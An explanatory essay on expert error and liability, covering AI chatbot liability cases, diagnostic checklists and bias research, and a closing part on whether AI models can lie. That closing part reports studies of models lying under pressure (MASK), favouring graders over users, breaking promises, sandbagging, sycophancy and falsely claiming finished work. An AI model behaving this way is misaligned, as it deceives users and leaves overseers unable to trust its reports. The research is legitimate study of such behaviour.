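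- The developer must choose training data with care, test the system, build in safeguards and correct problems as they appear. A warning does not excuse a badly designed system.
- A company that fine-tunes the model, meaning that it trains it further for a particular use, must do so with reasonable care.
- The deployer, which offers the system to clients, must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use.
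- A professional who relies on the system keeps her own duties. If she owes clients the highest standard of care, as a trustee does, using AI does not lower it.

Ayres and Balkin also expect users to check what a language model produces before they publish damaging claims about someone. The tribunal in *Moffatt* saw no reason why a customer should have to double-check one part of the airline's website against another. The two positions are consistent if the duty to check falls on those who pass the advice on. A lawyer can look up a case that a chatbot cites far more easily than her client can. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented and then standing by those cases. The fine was a penalty for misleading the court and did not compensate a client.

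The Hand formula suggests that the duty to check will shrink as AI systems improve. Suppose checking an answer costs a lawyer 2 and an undetected error costs her client 500. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, the expected loss is 5, so she should check. If one in a thousand is wrong, the expected loss is 0.5, so she does not have to. Ayres and Balkin likewise expect that users may one day reasonably rely on some models. The remaining errors would then reach clients without anyone being negligent. The formula can also support a finding of negligence against an expert who refuses to use AI. Peters cites another opinion in which Hand warned that an entire profession can be too slow to adopt new tools.

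A careful developer can avoid liability just as a careful doctor can. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, finding that the journalist had not believed the claim, that Walters had shown no loss, and that OpenAI had warned users about errors and worked to reduce them. The court added that treating every false answer as negligence would amount to strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

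In the United States, clients can also sue under product liability law. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue claims against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not about the ideas it expressed. Product liability may therefore be easier to establish for a dangerous design than for a single piece of wrong advice.

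### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has extended strict liability to software. Directive 2024/2853 on product liability, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers AI systems placed on the market after that date. A client must show that the system was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused his loss, but he does not have to show that the developer was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, courts can presume a defect or a causal link that the client has shown to be likely. A company that substantially modifies a system outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer.

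These rules cover death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as Moffatt's. It is also uncertain how far they cover wrong advice. One wrong answer does not necessarily make a system defective if nobody could expect it to be right every time, and according to the directive's preamble, information is not a product. In a case under the previous directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her foot. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the newspaper was not a defective product. If an AI system gave the same advice, the error would come from how the software works, but the courts have not yet settled whether that difference is enough for the rules to apply.

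A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped clients who have to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European client who loses only money through a chatbot's advice therefore still depends on national contract and negligence law, and in most cases has to prove that a company was careless without being able to examine its systems.

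## Checklists, diagnostic pauses and training against bias

Negligence law gives experts a reason to be careful, but not a method for avoiding mistakes. The right method depends on why competent experts make them. For example, a mechanic might see coolant on a radiator and replace the radiator, when the coolant had sprayed from a loose hose.

| Explanation | What went wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
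| Forgotten step | She usually checks the hoses but skipped them today | A checklist |
| Biased thinking | She had replaced two radiators that morning and stopped looking once she saw the coolant | A deliberate pause to reconsider, or training to recognise biases |
| Missing knowledge | She did not know that a loose hose can wet the radiator | Training in the subject, or a list of possible causes |

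Psychologists call the mechanic's reliance on recent cases availability bias, and her decision to stop looking too early premature closure. The remedies are not interchangeable, since pausing will not help a mechanic think of the hose problem if she has never heard of it.

### An inspection checklist in a garage chain

Jackson and Schneider worked with an American chain of 11 garages. The owner gave mechanics at three of them an inspection checklist for about a month and had a supervisor collect the completed forms. Mechanics used the list on only 215 of 717 visits, yet revenue per visit rose by a little over 20%, or about $42. Raising the mechanics' commission by a tenth, from 17.6% of revenue to about 19.3%, would have had the same effect.

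The two methods worked differently, however. When the firm raised mechanics' commission, they sold more expensive repairs, but the total value of their recommendations did not rise. With the checklist, they recommended more, did about 12% more repairs per visit and worked about three and a half hours longer a week. Many of the extra jobs were cheap. The checklist came in two versions, and mechanics did more wiper and light repairs when those items were at the top than when they were at the bottom. The list seems to have reminded them of things they would otherwise have skipped, at least until their attention faded.

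Jackson and Schneider did not check whether the cars needed the extra repairs. Many probably did, because the state has no compulsory inspections and faults may have built up for years. Clients can also see some faults, such as a dead bulb. Clients were as likely as before to return within six months, but that is weak evidence that the repairs were needed, since they may not have noticed an unnecessary one. The mechanics earned most of their pay from commission, and a longer inspection gave them more to sell. To settle the question, researchers would have to plant faults in cars, as Schneider did in his earlier study, and count how many the mechanics found with and without the checklist.

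The experiment is better evidence about effort than about skill. The mechanics received no training, and their supervisor said they already knew about such checklists. When he stopped collecting the forms, the mechanics stopped using them, although blank copies were still available, and revenue fell back to its old level. If the list had taught them something, part of the gain should have lasted. They also had little reason to continue. They earned $15.84 for each extra hour, slightly less than their usual $16.23, while the firm made an extra $317 per mechanic per week. In an earlier version of the paper, *Reducing Moral Hazard in Employment Relationships* (2013), Jackson and Schneider describe the monitored checklist as a form of managerial control.

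### Why results from surgery do not carry over

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from operating theatres and is mixed, as Jackson and Schneider summarise. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported that complications and deaths fell by about 40% after eight hospitals adopted a surgical safety checklist. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues found no meaningful change when a government policy made Canadian hospitals use one. They pointed out that hospitals in the earlier studies had chosen to adopt checklists and had often trained their staff at the same time, so the checklist itself may not have caused the improvement. Another possible explanation is that staff who have to use a checklist fill it in without carrying out the steps. Even in the eight hospitals, compliance with the items rose only from 34% to 57%.

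Whichever study is closer to the truth, diagnosis differs from the tasks on a surgical checklist. Those are steps that everyone in the room agrees on, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges, and a nurse can see whether the surgeon has done them. In one intensive-care programme, nurses could stop a doctor who left out a step, and infections fell by 66%. But a surgical team with the wrong diagnosis can complete every step correctly and still carry out an unnecessary operation.

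A diagnostic checklist has to help a doctor find an answer that nobody knows yet. A nurse cannot check whether the doctor has followed an instruction such as "Consider other diagnoses", because the doctor does it in her head. The garage list was closer to a surgical checklist, because it told mechanics to look at the wipers, which is much easier than working out why a car will not start.

### Lists of diagnoses and prompts to slow down

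A diagnostic checklist can name possible diagnoses or give general advice about thinking. Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested both with 90 medical students in Berlin, who diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath. One group only gave a diagnosis. Another had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. The rest did the same using a list of 17 possible causes, which left out the right answer in half of the cases, and the students knew that this could happen.

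| Aid | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10 to 100) | Minutes per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 59 | 2:59 |
| Instruction to write down and rank alternatives | 53% | 65 | 3:28 |
| List that included the right answer | 75% | 73 | 3:52 |
| List that lacked the right answer | 43% | 68 | 4:20 |

The general instruction made no significant difference to accuracy, and the list helped only when it contained the answer. The drop from 49% to 43% could easily be chance. The rise in confidence was statistically significant even when the list lacked the answer, although those students were not right more often. None of the aids led students to order more tests or more relevant ones.

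On these averages, a list does more good than harm if it contains the right answer in at least one case in five. A list of common causes would easily meet that threshold in an emergency department. But it could harm clients with rare diseases that it leaves out, because their doctors may then be more confident in a wrong diagnosis. An AI system that suggests diagnoses could have the same effect.

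Other trials of checklists had mixed results. *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* cites experiments in which clinicians made fewer errors when they checked their reading of a heart tracing against a list. *Diagnostic Errors*, a 2022 study of trainee surgeons, found no significant benefit from giving them lists of diagnoses or twice as much time. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists who used checklists for mental disorders made fewer false diagnoses but missed more real disorders, and they felt more confident. A checklist with strict criteria can therefore reduce overtreatment but increase undertreatment.

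O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a prompt, built on the word SLOW, to make doctors ask whether they were sure, look for what was lacking, consider the opposite and think of the worst case. The 76 participants, from students to senior doctors, worked through ten cases written to mislead them. Those with the prompt got an average of 2.8 right and those without it got 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was smaller than planned because about three-quarters of the 300 recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers. Even so, given the margin of error, the prompt is unlikely to have improved the average by more than half a case in ten.

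Doctors who tried the prompt in separate interviews liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful. But in the trial it did not even slow participants down significantly, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some of them just clicked through it.

Justine Staal and colleagues pooled 29 experiments with 2,732 participants in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022). After leaving out three studies that had trained people with the tool beforehand, they found that the tools in the remaining studies raised accuracy by 0.2 standard deviations, a gain they call small but clinically important. It would lift an average doctor above about 58% of her colleagues instead of 50%. The researchers could not identify any factor that made the tools work better, which makes it hard for a hospital to choose one.

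### Reconsidering a first diagnosis

A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause in which the expert asks whether her first answer still fits. In the best-tested form, structured reflection, the doctor writes down which findings support her diagnosis, which contradict it and which she would expect but did not find. She then does the same for the alternatives.

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* (2010), Sílvia Mamede and colleagues studied 36 trainee doctors in Rotterdam. The trainees first worked on six cases, then quickly diagnosed eight new ones, four of which resembled earlier cases but had a different cause. Finally, they reflected on those four and reconsidered their diagnoses. The table shows average scores out of 4.

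| Trainees | Quick diagnosis, unfamiliar-looking cases | Quick diagnosis, cases like earlier ones | Same cases after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.31 |
| Second year | 2.19 | 1.55 | 2.03 |

Recent cases misled only the second-year trainees. The first-years did better on the cases that looked familiar. Reflection helped both groups, but no trainees reviewed the cases a second time without it, so part of the gain may come from seeing the case twice.

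Later experiments give reflection moderate support. *From Classroom to Clinic*, a review from December 2025, describes a study of 79 trainees who received cases with a referring doctor's diagnosis attached. Reflection reduced the share who accepted a misleading diagnosis from 25.9% to 17.6%. When the referring diagnosis was right, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 62.0%, so reflection did not just make the trainees more suspicious. Reflection of this kind would be useful to a doctor giving a second opinion. However, *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* reports an experiment with cases of dengue fever in which reflection did not always correct the error.

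Reflection also takes time. Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010) quotes Steven Pauker and John Wong's editorial on the Rotterdam study, in which they wrote that reflection "must be applied selectively to be practical". They saw no clear way to tell when a useful shortcut has become a harmful bias. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis too early no longer doubts it, so she cannot rely on doubt to prompt reflection.

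One solution is to tie the pause to an event. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults*, a review from September 2026, recommends a time-out when a treatment does not work as expected. If an asthma drug brings no relief, the doctor should ask whether the client has asthma before adding another drug. A garage could do the same whenever a car comes back with the same leak. However, a pause triggered by failure would miss unnecessary treatments that seem to work.

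### Is it bias or missing knowledge?

Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, blames many diagnostic errors on biases in fast, intuitive thinking. He wants doctors to learn to recognize risky situations and then switch to slow, analytical thinking. Geoff Norman, who studies medical education, disagrees. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning* (Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, 2024) argues that both kinds of thinking produce errors, and that the cause is a lack of access to the right knowledge.

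The dispute affects what medical schools teach. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025), a lecture for new emergency doctors, says that medical errors are "largely due to errors of cognition rather than lack of knowledge". *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine* (Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues, 2024) advises teachers in the same specialty not to teach debiasing at all.

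The best evidence for Croskerry's view comes from experiments that give doctors a misleading cue at random, so missing knowledge alone cannot explain why those who see it do worse. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 trainees read a Wikipedia entry about a disease. Six hours later, they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that merely resembled that disease, compared with 0.70 on cases that resembled a disease they had not read about.

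In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students written cases, some with a striking but irrelevant detail. In a case of liver cirrhosis, for example, the detail suggested that an old prostate cancer had returned. When the detail came at the start, the average score fell from 0.27 to 0.11 out of 1, and students spent 11% less time on each word, as if they had already made up their minds. When it came at the end, the score fell to 0.17, but reading time did not change significantly. Students were told that they should hurry and that first impressions are often correct, which may have exaggerated the effect.

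The main evidence for Norman's view comes from attempts to teach people to correct their biases. Pelaccia and colleagues describe a trial in which Sherbino taught medical students to recognise and counter their biases, and these students made as many errors as those who did not take the course. They also report that specialists in diagnostic error could not agree on which biases a written case showed, and found twice as many when the last sentence said that the diagnosis was wrong. Hindsight may therefore account for much of the bias that reviewers find in past errors.

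Slower thinking is not reliably better either. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, 117 trainees took an average of 115 seconds over correct diagnoses and 129 over wrong ones. Hard cases take longer, so this does not show that extra time is useless. The same experiment also used Mamede's method but did not reproduce the effect of recent cases.

Courses on bias have had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals who learned about biases diagnosed bipolar disorder in children more accurately. That course dealt with one condition, so it may also have taught them about the disorder. *Teaching critical thinking* (2019), which favours such courses, attributes the mixed results partly to weak methods. There is also little evidence that the lessons carry over to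 new situations. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* found 12 suitable articles on bias training in general, and only one study that properly tested whether the lessons carry over.

The most informative trial combines the two theories. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues had 91 trainee doctors in Brazil spend two hours comparing similar diseases, involving either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea, to learn which findings distinguish them. A week later the researchers showed them a misleading case and then tested them.

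| Average score out of 1 | Trained in these diseases | Trained in other diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases like the misleading one | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Other cases | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The misleading case did bias doctors without the relevant training, lowering their scores by 0.17 points (the scores in the table are rounded). Knowledge of the diseases protected doctors who had the training, although it did not improve their scores when nothing was misleading them. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern among 62 physicians. Those who knew more about the diseases gave the misleading diagnosis about a third as often as those who knew less.

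Norman's position has better evidence as a guide to teaching. In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2017), Norman, Monteiro and colleagues concluded that teaching doctors to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them to reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits. The students in Al Essa's experiment averaged only 0.27 even without a distracting detail, so removing the bias would not have prevented most of their errors.

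Norman's position is less convincing as an account of causes. "Lack of access" to knowledge covers both a doctor who has never heard of a disease and one who knows it well but did not think of it because of the case she saw that morning. Croskerry would call the second doctor biased, and it is hard to see what experiment could prove either Norman or Croskerry wrong. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) found that expertise and a habit of questioning one's first answer were both associated with fewer misconceptions about what a test result means.

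### Why the tools need a willing user

In nearly all of these trials, the participants had nothing to gain from a wrong diagnosis. A dentist who wants to sell a filling can pause, consider the alternatives, correctly conclude that the tooth is fine and recommend the filling anyway. A completed checklist may even make her advice look more thorough.

A tool also does little to improve the diagnoses of an expert who earns more by guessing. Suppose a checklist halves the cost of diagnosis in the example garage, so that a perfect one costs 5 instead of 10. With equal margins of 40 and no failure penalty, the mechanic earns 35 by diagnosing and 40 by guessing, so she doesn't use the checklist. If instead the margins are 40 on the minor repair and 20 on the major one, with a penalty of 50 for failed minor repairs, she already had a reason to diagnose with 80% precision without the checklist. The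 checklist makes a perfect diagnosis her most profitable choice and raises her profit from 23.6 to 27.

Monitoring can replace some of this financial motive, as it did in the garage chain, but a supervisor sees only the completed checklist. The mechanics wrote detailed notes on their checklists during trials of a few weeks, but Jackson and Schneider leave open whether they would become complacent later. Researchers in India could treat the share of essential questions a doctor asked as a sign of effort partly because she did not know anyone was counting. The count would be a less reliable sign if her pay or job depended on it, because she could ask the questions without listening to the answers.

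Some checklist entries are harder to fake than others. A mechanic can tick "tyres checked" without looking at the tyres, but she has to measure the tread to record its depth in millimetres. If she invents the figures, a supervisor who measures one car in twenty will soon notice. Similarly, a doctor can record the finding that fits her diagnosis least well, and a colleague can compare it with the patient's record.

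## Does the difference between fraud and honest error apply to trained AI systems?

A mechanic who writes down a tread depth she never measured is lying, because she knows she did not measure it. It is less clear what to call the same false report from an AI system. When a human expert commits fraud, she normally believes her statement is false, intends the client to accept it, and gains from it, though the gain is not essential.

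Whether a trained model can meet these conditions affects how its wrong answers can be corrected. Better information may help if the model lacks a fact, but it will not help if the model has the fact and states something else.

### How MASK measures belief

Many tests of whether language models tell the truth mainly measure how much they know. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure honesty separately. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver believes it. Their test has 1,500 examples, each about a factual claim whose truth the researchers know. It works in four steps:

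1. The researchers ask the model about the claim three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no claims, they add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief on the matter.
2. In a separate conversation, they put the model in a situation where the truth is inconvenient. One such prompt, which *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reproduces, casts the model as an Apple customer service representative who must protect the company's image. A customer demands a yes or no on whether outside investigations linked Apple to forced labour.
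3. A second language model reads the answers and extracts the position each one takes. It marks non-committal answers as evasive.
4. A program compares the statement under pressure with the belief, which measures honesty, and the belief with the truth, which measures accuracy.

For example, the claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% is true, since the rate was 11.4%. The table shows the four possible results, alongside a mechanic in a similar position whose client needs only a gasket.

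| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Honest? | Accurate? | Similar mechanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes | Finds the worn gasket and says so |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes | Finds the worn gasket and recommends a radiator |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No | Sincerely thinks the radiator is broken and recommends a new one |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No | Thinks the radiator is broken, but sells a gasket so that the owner will have to come back |

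In the last row the statement happens to be true, but it is still a lie, because accuracy here refers to the belief.

Like the interviews that revealed doctors' know-do gap, this design can detect a difference between the two answers but cannot show what caused it.

### Scores in 2025 and since

Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models, ranging from 27% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

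Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard tests models on 500 unpublished examples. As of September 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning avoided lying in 95% of them, and Mistral Medium 3 in 43%. These scores somewhat overstate the models' honesty, because they count evasive answers and cases where the model has no stable belief as not lying. Such cases make up roughly 25% to 35% of the total, so a model that scores 60% may have answered honestly only 25% to 35% of the time. The prompts were also designed to trip up seven older models, so the scores don't show how often models lie in ordinary use.

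Newer results vary widely. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* previews tests of seven more recent models. Most fit the old pattern of high accuracy and low honesty, but two of the most accurate were much more honest than the pattern predicts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives gpt-oss-120b an adjusted honesty score of 88.3%, while the report's own model and most of the others scored around 45%. Developers can also change the score without teaching a model any new facts. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B while it answered, which raised its honesty score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%.

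### Do consistent answers amount to belief?

Ren and colleagues accept that a model without beliefs could not lie. They leave open whether models believe things as people do, and define a belief as an answer that the model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie. In their view, the model also uses the fact elsewhere, so the answer is more than a stock phrase. For example, a model that names Paris as the capital of France will also give directions to Paris when asked the way to the capital. In their tests, larger models gave consistent answers more often.

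There is also evidence that models still have the right answer when they give a false one. In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026), researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to lie when answering 100 questions, and it gave correct answers 32% of the time. After they removed a small set of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, it answered correctly 92% of the time under the same instructions. Removing weights is unlikely to have taught the model the answers, so it probably had the information already.

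A sceptic can reply that a handful of matching answers is weak evidence of belief, since a printed repair manual also gives the same answer every time. But the manual cannot use its contents for anything else, so the directions to Paris are better evidence than repetition.

Training also shapes the neutral answers, which is a harder problem. If developers rewarded a model for giving an approved answer to some question, it may give that answer in every setting, and MASK will record it as the model's belief. An employee who repeats the company line both at work and at home would pass as honest in the same way. For 274 of the 1,000 public examples, the researchers did not ask the model about its beliefs, but assumed that it accepted the fact supplied in the prompt.

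Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether it had lied. Its replies matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the labels but is weaker evidence of what the model believed, because anyone who knew the facts could read the conversation and see that the earlier answer was false.

The modest definition is enough to tell kinds of error apart. If a model reliably gives the right answer in neutral conditions and the wrong one under pressure, its error is not due to missing facts, whether or not its answers are beliefs in the full human sense.

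### Is there an intention to deceive?

Ren and colleagues chose situations for MASK in which a false answer would probably mislead someone, rather than testing for intention. But in most categories, 15% to 25% of the prompts are direct requests for a false position, as are about half of those on disinformation. A model that writes a false press release on request has not deceived the person who asked for it, although the release may deceive its readers. Other answers may be role-play, like an actor's lines.

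The company xAI has changed its grading for this reason. Its version of the test does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role, according to the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. On that version, Grok 4.6 was dishonest in 1.90% of cases and Grok 4.5 in 0.67%. An earlier xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. These figures cannot show how much of the difference comes from the grading, because the models and their training changed too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes penalising harmful tendencies during training.

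A model that changes what it says depending on what the listener can check, or that hides what it has done, would be better evidence of intention. MASK does not test for either behavior. Ren and colleagues count only false statements, not deception by omission, so a model could conceal a problem from a client and still score well.

The weight-editing experiment gives some reason to doubt that models have a separate mechanism for deceiving people. The researchers used different kinds of examples to choose which weights to remove, then measured how often five small models lied.

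| Examples used to choose the weights | Average change in lying rate |
|---|---|
| Falsehoods the model was ordered to tell | −13.5 points |
| Falsehoods told as fiction | −22.2 points |
| Falsehoods presented as mistakes | −18.3 points |
| True statements in other words | +0.1 points |

The edits seem to have weakened the models' ability to produce false statements of any kind. If lying depended on its own mechanism, examples of lies told on instruction should have worked best, but they did not. The largest of the five models had only about 8 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the most capable systems.

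A model's MASK score may also be a poor predictor of how well it deceives in other settings. *Lies We Can See* (2026) found no significant link between the MASK scores of 12 models and their success as impostors in a social deduction game, but the sample was too small to rule out a link.

### The view that models are indifferent to truth

A liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted the liar with the bullshitter, who does not care whether what he says is true. In a passage quoted by Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt writes that the bullshitter may not intend to deceive anyone about the facts, but does mislead people about what he is up to. One example is a student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading.

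Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth, even when it is right. In their account, its function is to produce text that reads as if a person had written it. They reason that either the program has no intentions, and so no intention to tell the truth, or it intends to pass as a normal conversation partner. On this view, a chatbot's wrong diagnosis is not a lie, but it is not an honest error either, because an honest expert is trying to be right.

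One objection is that a system can be indifferent to the truth and still give answers that depend on it. A thermometer is indifferent to the temperature, but people trust it because its makers built it so that the reading depends on the temperature. Developers now train models on many tasks in which an automatic grader checks the answer. On those tasks, training makes the answers depend on the truth, whatever the model's attitude. The objection is weaker where nothing in the training rewarded accuracy, which may be why chatbots invent court cases that sound real.

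MASK does not refute the indifference view. A program that only imitates people would also change its answer under pressure, since a denial is the more natural text for a loyal company spokesperson. But comparing a model's answers with and without pressure can help a client decide which of two answers to doubt, whereas calling the model indifferent cannot, because that label applies to everything it produces.

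Under *Derry v Peek*, a human expert's indifference to the truth counts as deceit, so it is not really a third category between fraud and honest error. If courts applied that rule to models and accepted the view that models are indifferent to the truth, every false statement by a chatbot would be deceit, however careful its developer had been.

### What a model could gain

The closest thing a model has to financial gain is reward. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic test. Training favours convincing answers if the grader cannot distinguish them from correct ones, and it also favours guessing if the grader gives no credit for expressing uncertainty.

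This explains how a model can develop a habit of pleasing its grader, but not whether it acts in order to please it. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that follows the developers' wishes.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way to separate the two. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, according to which the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

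share of answers in style A when the grader prefers A − share in style A when users prefer A.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the users'. The documents have to mention both preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's might infer that users share it. The undercover study of computer repairs for insured clients used the same logic.

The researchers used the method to measure a gap between grader and users of 29 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and 83 in a version that had learned to cheat on programming tests when other researchers trained it. They also tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions favored the grader more, while their preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law changed much less.

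The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but cannot finish its task without it. In one condition, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, they said the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

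| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore honest mainly when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar result. All the o3 results come from a single training run, and the finished model, which also had safety training, may behave differently. The invented documents could also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not check.

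### Is a habit selected by reward a motive?

A model can earn high rewards without representing the grader. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to always skip difficult software tests. The Indian doctors who recommended unneeded medicines even in interviews may have had a similar habit that no longer depended on profit.

One way to tell a motive from a habit is to see whether the behaviour continues when it is no longer rewarded. A mechanic who sells unnecessary radiators for the commission will stop once she learns it has ended, while one who was trained to replace every wet radiator will carry on. By this standard, the late version of o3 had something close to a motive, because its behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader.

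Critics can say that a real motive requires something to be good or bad for the model, which no test of behaviour can establish. Højmark and colleagues do not claim to know why a model seeks approval. It may seek approval for its own sake or to protect another goal, such as avoiding changes to its weights. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several similar motivations that are about equally plausible. These differences matter less to clients than to researchers. A mechanic who lies to please her boss is as dishonest as one who lies for money. The money may also go to someone other than whoever gives the advice, such as a company whose chatbot sells better because it sounds confident.

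Researchers can also deliberately give a model a hidden aim, so they know what an audit should find. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model for testing methods of auditing AI systems. It exploits flaws in its graders and conceals that it does so.

### Three cases

Suppose a client tells an AI system that his radiator is wet, and the system recommends a new radiator because nothing in its training data mentioned that a loose hose can spray coolant on it. If it gives the same answer however he asks, it has made the equivalent of an honest error, since its statement matches its mistaken belief. If the answer changes between attempts, there is no stable belief for the statement to contradict, so MASK would not count it as a lie. A confident answer would still be misleading, like that of a mechanic who names a part without looking at the car. Deliberate underperformance can also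 look like inability. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude model had the correct answers but submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

If the system says it has checked the manufacturer's repair manual but never opened it, this is closer to fraud. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports a test by Apollo Research in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Ignorance of cars or programming cannot explain a false statement about what the system has just done, if it still has the record. For the same reason, overcharging by a garage is stronger evidence of dishonesty than an unnecessary repair.

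The false claim may still be innocent. Reports of finished work usually say that somebody checked it, so a model that imitates such reports may add the sentence automatically. Researchers could show the same model the record in a separate conversation and ask whether it had opened the manual. If it answers correctly, it can read the record, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the claim. They could then tell the model that the client will also see the record. If it stops making the false claim, that would be evidence that it intended to deceive.

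In the third case, the client says he is sure the radiator is cracked, and the system agrees, although it would have suggested checking the hose if he had said nothing. Researchers call this sycophancy. The first condition for fraud seems to be met because the system had the better answer, but the client's opinion is also evidence, since he may have seen the crack. Ren and colleagues left out prompts that claim new evidence because an honest model might change its belief in response.

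Researchers could separate persuasion from flattery by attributing the client's opinion to a stranger. A model that gives way only when the opinion is the client's is responding to the client rather than the evidence. The nearest human comparison is a provider who prescribes antibiotics because she thinks the parents want them. Sycophancy could also be a habit that graders have rewarded. The method Højmark and colleagues used to measure reward-seeking might show whether it is more than that. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers says the method could be used to study sycophancy, but that they have not explored such uses much.

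### Which safeguards depend on the answer

Some safeguards, such as laws against deceit and the lie detectors that developers use during training, work only if somebody can tell a lie from a mistake. Limits on how often a model may lie also depend on what counts as lying. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI had set itself a limit of 50% on MASK but released Grok Code Fast 1 with a rate of 71.9%. The company argued that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. Under such a limit, a failing model could pass without any change in its behaviour if role-play stopped counting as lying.

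Other safeguards work whatever the cause of the error. A client who can see a record of what a system did can reject a false claim about what it checked without knowing why the system made it. An independent source can expose a wrong diagnosis whether the system was ignorant, flattering or deceptive. A requirement that the company offering the system pay when its advice fails would cover all three cases, and negligence law likewise does not require proof of intent.

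Developers still need the distinction when they decide what to fix. Adding repair manuals to the training data may correct the mistake about the hose, but it does not train a model to stop claiming to have read a manual it never opened.

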